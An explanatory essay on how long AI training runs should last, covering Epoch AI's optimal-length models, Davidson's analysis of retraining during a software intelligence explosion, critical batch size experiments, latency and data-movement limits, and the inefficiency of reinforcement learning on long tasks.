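| Chips, methods and budgets | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

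Rising budgets cut the best run length from 3.6 years to 9.1 months when the developer buys all its chips at the start, but have no effect when it can add chips during the run. Suppose a developer expects another $100 million next month. If it starts the run now, it can still spend that money next month on the same chips it would have bought by waiting, and add them to the run. Waiting therefore helps only because the money it already has would buy better chips later, and that gain depends on hardware progress alone. Sevilla and colleagues call adding chips during a run "hardware swapping", though in their equations the old chips keep running alongside the new ones.

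Methods are different, because a developer chooses much of the training recipe at the start. A month's delay would give the whole run a better recipe, including the work done on chips bought later. The faster the budget grows, the more of the run's compute comes from those later chips, so rising budgets matter again. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026. If g_H, g_I and g_S are the growth rates of hardware, investment and software, and G is g_H + g_I, the best length L satisfies

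(1 + g_S/G) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/G²) × (e^(G × L) − 1) = 1

There is no neat formula for L, but with the rates above the two sides balance at 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

Sevilla and colleagues expect real runs to be shorter than these figures. Progress is uncertain, which gives companies a reason not to commit money to one long project. Hardware also breaks down. When Meta trained its language model OPT on a cluster of 128 machines, failures kept it from training for more than a day or two at a time.

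### Faster progress means shorter runs

The weakest number in the 2022 calculation was the rate of algorithmic progress, because it came from image recognition and predated most work on large language models. In 2025 Epoch AI updated the case in which chips and methods both improve. It now estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips' performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35. The best length becomes

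L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and at that rate they would reach this limit around May 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so developers who reach the limit will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

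The update leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can now add chips to a run with some engineering effort. Under the May 2026 equation, this does not quite make budgets irrelevant. With the newer rates for chips and methods, and budgets growing at the rate in the 2022 estimate, the equation gives a run length of about 6.6 months.

If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, the best length for a training run would be 1/(ln 10 + ln 1.35), or about 4.6 months. Progress that fast may not be far off. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that this was not due to faster growth in training compute. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain would become roughly eightfold, and the best run would last about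 five months.

In this model, very long runs make sense only when nothing else changes. If methods stopped improving and chips kept getting better by a factor of 1.35 a year, the best length would rise to 3.3 years. Progress in chips and methods limits run length here, so a developer would gain little from permission to train for longer. At the best length, a slightly longer run gains nothing, because the extra time only makes up for the older chips and methods.

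Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, falls slowly at first as a run's length moves away from the best one. A run that lasts x times as long as the best one gets x × e^(1−x) of the maximum, so a run twice as long gets 74% and one half as long gets 82%. At Epoch AI's 2025 rates, the best length is 8.6 months, and a three-month run gets 67%. A developer could easily prefer one of these shorter or longer runs for other reasons, such as wanting to release a model before a competitor does. But an eight-year run would end up with about 1/2,400 of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that finished on the same day.

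The model counts only effective compute, so it assumes that more chips can always make up for less time. Where that holds, developers have no reason to choose very long runs. But an AI might still need eight years of training if some of its lessons have to wait for elections or annual accounts. For those lessons, the relevant g is zero, unless better methods reduce the number of lessons. The best plan is then to start at once and carry on for as long as it takes, because a rival who started a year later would finish a year later.

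### Do developers behave this way?

In 2023, a research mentorship programme for Harvard students and Epoch AI staff tested the model on past training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs in the initial dataset had the necessary information, mainly because developers often do not report training time. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That is within every limit in the table above, but longer than the 5.4-month limit that the strictest case gave with a newer estimate of algorithmic progress.

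The limits held up, but the evidence did not support the reasoning behind them. If developers delayed their runs to get better chips, they should have used recent ones. The average run used a chip that had been out for about two and a half years and gave roughly half the performance per dollar of the best available. The more expensive runs were no better in this respect. Longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, since their developers had given up the chance to wait for better ones. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which the data included just four runs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that they and other researchers do not usually plan around future hardware because it is too hard to predict.

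Developers have good reasons to ignore the trade-off. A new generation of chips comes out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't get a developer better chips. A company also keeps its chips when a run ends, and can use them for the next model or rent them out. The equation counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run, so it overstates how wasteful it is to buy them shortly before the deadline.

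The student who ran the test was more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85% confident that this would stay true, but still found the upper limits plausible. Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that, because many laboratories start at different times, whichever releases the largest model in a given quarter will tend to have had the run closest to the best length, whether or not anybody planned it. This is reasonable if compute decides who wins, but a run somewhat longer or shorter than the best length is at such a small disadvantage that a better method or a larger budget could easily outweigh it.

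One of the model's creators has since accepted that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. A company in a hurry will stop training earlier than one that only wants the most compute for its money. The formula can therefore give a reasonable upper limit on run length even if no developer has used it.

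### Upgrading a run midway

Another objection is that a developer may not have to commit to particular chips and learning methods at the start. Training programs regularly save the state of a model to disk so that they can resume after a crash. A developer could load a half-trained model onto new chips and continue with a better learning method. If such upgrades had no drawbacks, a run could continue for years without falling behind runs that started later, and there would be no reason to wait before starting.

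In practice, upgrades have drawbacks. A new generation of chips usually has more memory and handles different number formats, so it suits models of a different size and shape. Some effects of early training may also be hard to undo. When DeepMind researchers trained an image generator called BigGAN, they found that going back thousands of steps did not always save a run that had become unstable.

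OpenAI repeatedly changed the design and settings of OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, while the system was training. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final settings. The new version needed only 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the original, although OpenAI had needed the original run to find those settings.

The loss from continuing to train an old model depends on what has changed since the run began. Better data might be easy to add to a half-trained model, but a new design might require starting over. The 10.2-month case assumes that developers can add chips during a run without losing progress but can't change the training recipe. If they learn to change the recipe with little loss too, the best run length could be far longer, and a system that needed years of training would lose much less by starting early.

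### Retraining when AI does the research

Tom Davidson examined a later stage, at which AI systems do all AI research. Better algorithms would then make better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and progress might accelerate without new chips. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that a new algorithm often helps only after somebody has trained a model with it, which takes months. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson asked how much difference this delay would make.

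He measured acceleration by how many times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. One doubling of software means that the same capability takes half as much compute. His central estimate, leaving retraining aside, was about five doublings, though he thought it could be as few as two or more than ten. Retraining raises five to six. Suppose that each new generation of AI takes twelve months of research and three months of training:

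1. The cycle initially takes 15 months.
2. After five doublings, AI researchers work twice as fast, and the research takes six months. The developer has used all five doublings to make its models more capable, with as much compute per run as before, so training still takes three months. The cycle is down to nine months, which is not yet half.
3. A sixth doubling halves the compute needed for a given model. The developer takes this gain as speed, and trains an equally capable model in a month and a half. The cycle now takes seven and a half months, half of what it took at first.

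With retraining, progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. The delay is larger when acceleration would otherwise have been very fast. For example, if one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining means it takes two.

The calculation assumes that research and training alternate. Researchers can work on the next algorithm while the current model is training, so retraining should slow progress less than the calculation suggests. A more serious assumption is that a run with half the compute takes half the time. For the cycle to run 16 times as fast, training would have to take less than six days instead of three months. Davidson notes that if developers cannot spread training over enough chips, retraining could slow progress much more.

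### From five months to sixteen

Davidson also built a toy spreadsheet model that begins on the day a developer finishes training an AI that can do all AI research. The training run used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. From then on, half of that computing power goes to research on algorithms and half to further training. The AI researchers' productivity rises in step with the total effective compute that has gone into their training. In a comparison version without retraining, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers better. In the main case, software in both versions would take 35 days to double if research labour stayed fixed, a pace Davidson puts at about ten times today's.

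The results are the number of months until capabilities become infinite. Capabilities cannot actually become infinite, and Davidson expects some other limit to stop them first, but the figure is a convenient measure of the process's speed. The total is finite because each stage is shorter than the one before. If software has to double N times before the pace doubles, and the first software doubling takes d months, the total without retraining is roughly N × d/ln 2. With N = 3 and d = 1.2, that is 5.2 months, close to the 5 in Davidson's spreadsheet.

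| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run of 100 days | Months with retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson published the results for the two run lengths separately and defined N differently each time. For the 30-day results, he defined it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. That cannot be right, because a higher N would then mean a higher return on research and a faster explosion, whereas in his results a higher N makes the explosion slower. The definition in the table above is consistent with his results.

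Retraining triples the time when the first run takes 100 days and doubles it when the first run takes 30. In the 100-day case, most of the delay comes at the beginning, because the first run represents 100 days of work by the whole cluster and further training on half the cluster adds to that slowly. Effective training compute reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100. By day 200 it reaches 13 times its starting value, because each operation spent on training then achieves far more.

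The spreadsheet gives a threefold delay and the simpler calculation gives 20% because they differ in what happens before AI takes over the research. In the simpler calculation, developers have been shortening their training runs all along as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, they have not, so AI research suddenly goes ten times faster while a training run still takes over three months. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is the better guide if automation comes abruptly, and the simpler calculation if it comes gradually.

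Epoch AI's formula suggests that a developer who expects software to double every month would do best with a training run of 1/ln 2 months, or about six weeks. That is closer to Davidson's 30-day case than to his 100-day case, so his ten-month figure seems more realistic than his sixteen-month figure for a developer who adapts in time. Both figures use N = 3, but his central estimate of N was about five. At N = 4.3, the closest value he tried, even the 30-day case takes 16 months.

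Training time is a binding constraint in this model. Cutting the first run from 100 days to 30 shortens the time to the end point from sixteen months to ten. But the delay is only months, and it comes after the developer has built an AI that can replace its human researchers. The result is little help in estimating how long building that AI will take.

### What the retraining model takes for granted

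Davidson's question is about retraining from scratch, but his spreadsheet adds new training to the total from earlier runs, as if a developer could upgrade an old model midway without losing anything. Ege Erdil made a version in which each new model has to start from scratch. If upgrades are as inefficient as they were for OpenAI Five, Davidson's figures for the delay are too low.

Some improvements, however, need no new training run. Davidson mentions better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running a finished model, and he thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. The possible size of these gains is uncertain. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing them out. If that is right, the gains available without new pretraining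 are limited by what the base model has already learned.

The spreadsheet also assumes that more AI labour means proportionally more research. Phil Trammell questions this in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well people or AI systems can divide the work and combine the results, which models of an intelligence explosion leave out. Such a limit would slow progress with or without retraining, and would make retraining a smaller part of the total delay.

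The argument about training time still depends most on the assumption that runs can keep getting shorter. Suppose no run could take less than 30 days, however good the methods and however many chips a developer had. Progress would accelerate until AI researchers were inventing methods faster than anyone could train models with them. After that, a new generation could arrive at most once a month. Each might be far better than the last, but the time between generations would stop shrinking. If the minimum were eight years, training would take up most of the cycle from the beginning, and automating research would hardly shorten the cycle unless the AI researchers found a way for models to learn the same things from fewer lessons.

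## Experiments on how far training can be run in parallel

To measure how much of a training run has to happen in sequence, researchers have trained the same model several times with different numbers of examples per update and counted the updates each run needed. For pretraining, the minimum number of updates is low, and it falls as training methods improve.

### Why updates come one after another

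Each update starts from a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's error. The gradient is accurate only for the model's current parameters, so the training program has to compute a new one after each update.

The examples within one update, called a batch, can be processed in parallel because they all use the same parameters. A thousand chips can each process a share of the batch and then average their results. In a larger batch, the quirks of individual examples cancel out, so the gradient better indicates how to change the parameters. The program can then safely make a larger change in each update, and the model needs fewer updates.

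McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this stops helping. If the batch is very small, its gradient is mostly noise, and ten updates in a row achieve little more than one update on ten times as many examples. If the batch is very large, any two batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation for almost no benefit. Under some simplifying assumptions, the progress from one step is

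progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

where B is the batch size and the noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. When B equals the noise scale, a step achieves half of what a noiseless step would.

### What fewer steps cost

Adding up this progress over a whole run gives a relation between the number of steps and the amount of data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

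A run takes S steps to reach a chosen level of performance and processes E examples on the way. S_min is the fewest steps in which a run could reach that level, however large its batches, and E_min is the fewest examples it could use, however many steps it took. No run can achieve both minimums, because taking fewer steps always requires more examples.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. Since E is B × S, the relation gives the cost of any batch size:

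| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Half | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Double | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, each step makes half the possible progress, so the run needs 2 × S_min steps. Each step uses E_min/S_min examples, so the run uses 2 × E_min examples in total. Training at this size therefore takes twice the minimum time and twice the minimum computation. A larger batch can cut the number of steps by at most half, and the computation required rises rapidly as the batch grows.

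To test the relation, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on eight kinds of task at many batch sizes, choosing the best step size for each, and recorded how many steps and examples each run needed. The curve fitted well in most cases. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for OpenAI's Dota 2 system. The Dota figure is a lower bound because a full set of runs would have cost too much. Within a single run, the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more as the model improved.

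These results bear on whether copies of a model can pool their experience. In reinforcement learning, the critical batch size is roughly how much experience the copies can usefully gather between updates to the model. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be larger for harder tasks, including those with rare rewards or long delays, because each attempt then gives less information about what to change. If so, more copies can usefully practise at once on the tasks that need the most practice.

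### Measurements on language models

Language models can be trained with large batches too. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters for *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of steps. On the 2018 curve, that is about a fifth of the size at which the compute needed doubles. The critical batch size grew when they increased the training data, but hardly changed when they increased the number of parameters and kept the data fixed.

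*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula for D training tokens:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit it. The number of steps is the number of training tokens, D, divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.53. A developer who trains on ten times as much data therefore needs only about 3.4 times as many steps. Larger runs require more sequential updates, but most of the extra work can happen in parallel.

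The largest useful batch size may not keep growing. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the error. This batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. If it stays there, the number of steps in very long runs will have to grow in proportion to the amount of data.

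Many developers had estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the gradient, which takes much less compute than training at every batch size. The same experiments showed that, for the models tested, these estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. A developer who relied on them would have used needlessly small batches and trained for longer than necessary.

Merrill and colleagues then used their measurements to speed up a run. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical batch size rose. The model took 43% fewer steps than one trained with small batches throughout, and ended with a slightly lower error. A third model, trained with the largest batch from the start, took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch model, and its final error was only slightly higher, at 2.5506 against 2.5486.

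Small runs show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest error at each batch size varied by no more than 0.004, although training with the largest batch took about 5,000 steps, an eighth as many as with the smallest.

The details of the 2018 formula are now in doubt. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the formula does not fit runs that keep the step size constant for most of training and reduce it at the end, as many developers now do. In those runs, some intermediate batch size uses the least data, whereas under the formula a smaller batch always uses less. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also proposes a law in which the best batch size is larger than one. *Supercharging Olmo-core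 for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise formula as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate.

The idea of a minimum number of training steps has held up better. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports such a minimum for models that generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. With too few steps, a model of a given size could not reach a given target error at any batch size, even with a well-chosen step size. But each of these minimums is specific to a particular training method.

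### Better optimisers need fewer steps

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, but newer optimisers such as Muon make better use of large batches. For *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. Muon offered better trade-offs between training time and number of chips. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, AdamW needed more data than Muon to reach the same error, and the ratio did not shrink as batches grew. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) likewise puts Muon's critical batch size at or above AdamW's for a 320-million-parameter model.

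Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tried to find out how few steps would be enough. They trained models of 150 million parameters with batches so large that making them larger no longer helped. The best method, Gauss-Newton, which also takes account of how the gradient changes as the parameters move, reached the target error in 54 steps. Muon needed about 16 times as many, and SOAP, another recent optimiser, needed 292.

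The figure of 54 steps understates how much sequential work the method needs. Every run began from a model that had already had a short period of ordinary training. More importantly, each Gauss-Newton step contains a long calculation in which Muon makes many small updates to a simplified version of the model. The batch sizes Abreu and colleagues report imply about 1,800 of these inner updates per step, made one after another, or nearly 100,000 in total. Their program ran about 1.5 times slower than ordinary training, so the method does not yet save time.

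Still, the result weakens the idea that learning a given amount requires a fixed number of successive rounds of feedback. Training had to measure the model's errors afresh only 54 times, and the rest of the work was solving a mathematical problem, for which someone may find a faster method. A version that used less compute by treating each layer of the network separately needed 78 rounds, so a much simpler method kept much of the saving.

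Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found that the best optimiser at one batch size is not always the best at another. SOAP performed best with batches of up to 1 million tokens, but Shampoo, an older method, overtook it at 2 million. In another experiment, they increased the batch size 16-fold partway through a run, but kept making small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of roughly 85 million in which the parameters could move, where the error changes most sharply. Over the next 8% of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the harm caused by the larger batch size. Doing the same in 768 random directions removed almost none. Only a tiny part of learning may therefore need many small steps, at least over short stretches of training.

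All these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and most concerned pretraining on text.

### A run of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for a 671-billion-parameter model in 2024. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run takes about 940,000 steps. At 5 seconds a step, it lasts 54 days.

Doubling the batch to 32 million tokens and using twice as many chips keeps each step at 5 seconds. If 32 million is still well below the critical size, the number of steps halves and the run takes 27 days, with the same total computation. The formula from Zhang and colleagues suggests that this condition roughly holds.

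If 16 million tokens is already the critical batch size by the 2018 definition, the larger batch helps less. It cuts the run to about 700,000 steps and 41 days but raises the tokens needed to 22.5 trillion. Even an unlimited batch would leave about 470,000 steps, or 27 days.

The developer can also make each step faster. If the batch stays at 16 million and the number of chips doubles, each chip handles half as many examples and a step takes about 2.5 seconds. The run again takes 27 days, but the model learns exactly as before and needs no extra data. With ten times the original number of chips, the run would take five to six days if the work still divided perfectly.

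### Where more chips stop helping

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how many chips developers can split training across before it becomes much less efficient. Developers can give different chips different examples, different layers, different slices of a layer or different specialised subnetworks. Each method requires chips to exchange results. As a developer adds chips, each one has less to calculate between exchanges, and the network connecting them becomes the bottleneck.

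For a three-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips with an ordinary network, the researchers found that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They defined this as the point where chips achieve less than 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. Beyond that point, adding chips still shortens the run, but each chip helps less than the one before.

The absolute limit comes from latency, the short delay before a chip can finish even a tiny calculation or message. A model's layers have to work in order, because each uses the output of the one before. Every step goes through the layers forwards to produce an output and backwards to compute the gradient, with two large multiplications per layer each way. The shortest possible step is therefore

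4 × number of layers × latency

With 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, each step would take 3.6 milliseconds, and the 940,000 steps in the example above would take 56 minutes. No developer could train this fast at a sensible cost, but the calculation shows how little of the 54 days comes from having to do operations in order.

Larger models hit this limit because they train on more data, which takes more steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter and a batch of 4 million tokens. At 3.6 milliseconds a step, about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. That is enough to train a model of roughly 440 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. They call this the latency wall, because no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months.

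The largest runs today are probably still well short of both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a trend in which training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If that trend has held since Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs now use a little over 10^27 FLOP, about a twentieth of the size at which efficiency falls and less than a ten-thousandth of the size at the latency wall.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the shortest time for a training run grows with the square root of its compute. A run of 10^27 FLOP could finish in about 20 days without losing efficiency, and could not finish in less than about 15 hours. They stress that their compute figures could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which would change these times by a factor of between three and ten.

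The wall moves with the assumptions behind it:

| Change | Effect on the wall | New wall, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 16 million tokens instead of 4 million | 16 times higher | 3 × 10^32 |
| Half as many layers | 4 times higher | 8 × 10^31 |
| One tenth of the latency | 100 times higher | 2 × 10^33 |
| Six months instead of three | 4 times higher | 8 × 10^31 |

Batch size is the most promising of these. A tenfold cut in latency is probably close to the most that networks like today's could achieve, and there has been little research on how shallow a large model can be. A batch of 16 million, by contrast, is about what Merrill and colleagues measured. If the critical batch size also grows quickly with compute, as one set of results from DeepSeek suggests, the efficiency limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. The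 formula from Zhang and colleagues implies growth about midway between DeepSeek's results and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious assumption.

Better networks also help, and the specialised high-speed links available in 2024 would allow efficient runs of about 10^30 FLOP. At that year's rental prices, such a run would have cost more than a trillion dollars, so developers are likely to run out of money long before they reach the latency wall.

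The efficiency limit matters more for very fast progress. Davidson's retraining model starts with a 10^29 FLOP run, about four times the largest that an ordinary H100 network can train efficiently. At the efficiency limit, halving a run's compute would cut its time to about 71% of the original, whereas he assumes the time would halve. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay than he estimates, unless networks or batch sizes improve.

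### Problems that have to be solved in order

Some calculations cannot be sped up much by adding processors, even in theory. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems for AI are of this kind, including mathematical reasoning, planning and predicting how physical objects move. Progress on these problems would therefore require more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

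They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, so ten people could share the work. In a hard one, each number depends on numbers the solver has only just found. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

The formal version is based on the depth of a calculation, the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A problem is parallel if its depth can grow much more slowly than its size, as a power of the logarithm of that size, without requiring an unmanageable number of processors. Otherwise it is inherently serial. One example is predicting the states of a row of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbours' states. Eight simple rules can produce patterns that no known method can predict without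 working through essentially every stage.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does only a fixed number of sequential operations for each token it produces. This is too few to solve inherently serial problems in general. The model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token builds on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that refining output over many steps does not get image-style diffusion models around the limit if the network inside them has a fixed depth.

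The argument rests on the widely held but unproved belief that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps have no fast parallel solution. It also applies only to the hardest cases of each problem. Most cases in practice may be easier, and an approximate answer that a parallel method can find quickly may be good enough.

The hypothesis implies that running a capable AI may take time, however many chips it has, because it needs to think in sequence. It doesn't directly address how many updates a model needs in training to learn to think well. If anything, Liu and colleagues' argument suggests that thinking in sequence can make training less demanding, because a model that answered serial problems without intermediate steps would need exponentially more parameters, and exponentially more data to train them.

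In reinforcement learning, if a problem takes an hour of reasoning that can't be run in parallel, the model has to wait an hour before it can learn from the result, however many copies attempt it.

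## Studies of learning from long tasks

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but a model that practises week-long jobs may have to finish a week's work before anyone can score it. If so, the model should learn less from each unit of compute and each day of training as tasks get longer, and progress should slow just as AI reaches the kind of work that makes up most human jobs.

Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered $20,000 in 2026 for the best answers to a handful of questions, including why this slowdown had not come. He recalled two reasons for expecting it. The first was that with a "naive policy gradient", the AI has to do many days' worth of work before anyone can see whether it did it right, so the reward signal per FLOP falls. A policy gradient method makes the actions in a successful attempt more likely and those in a failed attempt less likely,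 and a naive one spreads the credit or blame over the whole attempt. The second was that developers had multiplied their reinforcement learning compute many times over between GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and could not afford to do so again immediately. Yet progress stayed fast, and may even have sped up.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated the size of the fall in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He counted information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely:

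1. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most a token can teach. Late in pretraining, the model can already guess much of what comes next, and a token offers about 3 bits.
2. A pass-or-fail task offers at most one bit per attempt. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on each competition maths problem, so it got less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.
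3. On software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that o3 writes a million tokens. Training on such tasks would offer less than a millionth of a bit per token.

By this measure, reinforcement learning for frontier models provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, and longer tasks lower the ratio further. An attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. Reinforcement learning is therefore even less efficient at making a fairly good model reliable.

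These figures are upper limits, and Ord notes that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Whether a program works matters a great deal to someone who wants a program, while much of pretraining teaches details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Scoring partial success could raise the limit above one bit per attempt, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

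### Ten thousand times more compute

Ord also looked at how much reinforcement learning had improved models, using OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later chart that included o3 fitted this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase taking the score from about 26% to 88%. By comparison, letting a model think for longer, with 100 times more compute when answering, was typically enough to go from 20% to 80%.

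Ord combined these slopes with other researchers' estimates and concluded that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. By October 2025, developers had increased reinforcement learning by about that much while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. A second million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. Ord expected that only one more tenfold increase would be cheap.

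In an online reply, one commenter pointed out that the inefficiency Ord describes in reinforcement learning does not by itself explain its shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, its progress would start later, but each further doubling of compute would bring the same improvement as in pretraining. To explain the shallow slope, the information gained per unit of compute has to keep falling during training.

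Each unit of compute allows fewer attempts if attempts keep getting longer. R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many attempts. Ord agreed that this could explain part of the shallow slope.

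The commenter blamed the rest partly on a shortage of good training tasks, which developers could fix by spending more on them. The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning would need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, rather than a million times more, to match 100 times more pretraining. Another commenter doubted that bits are a good measure of ability. By Ord's method, perhaps a millionth of the information in o3 came from reinforcement learning, yet o3 was much better than GPT-4o, an earlier model without that training.

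### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report already accounted for slow feedback. She used the brain to estimate how large a model would have to be, and then estimated how much training a model of that size would need. The training estimate multiplies the amount of data by an "effective horizon length", which rises when feedback takes longer or when rewards are rare or noisy. A run that needs 10^27 FLOP at an effective horizon of one second therefore needs 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP at one hour.

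Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of this idea in an experiment where they could set the horizon. A small network classified a series of handwritten digits, receiving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Each reward depended only on the latest answer, but the learning algorithm also credited it to earlier answers, over a horizon h that the researchers varied from 1 to 256. With a long horizon, the network had to learn from many examples which answer had earned which reward.

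They showed mathematically that the noise in the gradient should be roughly

noise = task noise + credit noise × (h + 1/h − 2)

At h = 1, the algorithm credits only the answer that earned the reward, and the second term is zero. At longer horizons the second term grows almost in proportion to h. More data can average out the noise, so the amount of data needed to reach a given skill should follow a straight line:

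data needed = fixed part + (constant × h)

The researchers trained networks of many sizes for about 34 million answers each and counted how many answers each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results followed the line closely, except at short horizons and for the larger networks. At very short horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the data needed, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen settings.

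Because of the fixed part, the data needed grows more slowly than the horizon. If the fixed part is 50 times the constant that multiplies the horizon, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplies the data needed by six (306/51), not by 256. Doubling the horizon doubles the data only when the fixed part is comparatively small, and Hilton and colleagues did not know whether this is true of any realistic task. Outside the toy experiment, they found that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the digits to use compute efficiently. A longer horizon is a plausible reason, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

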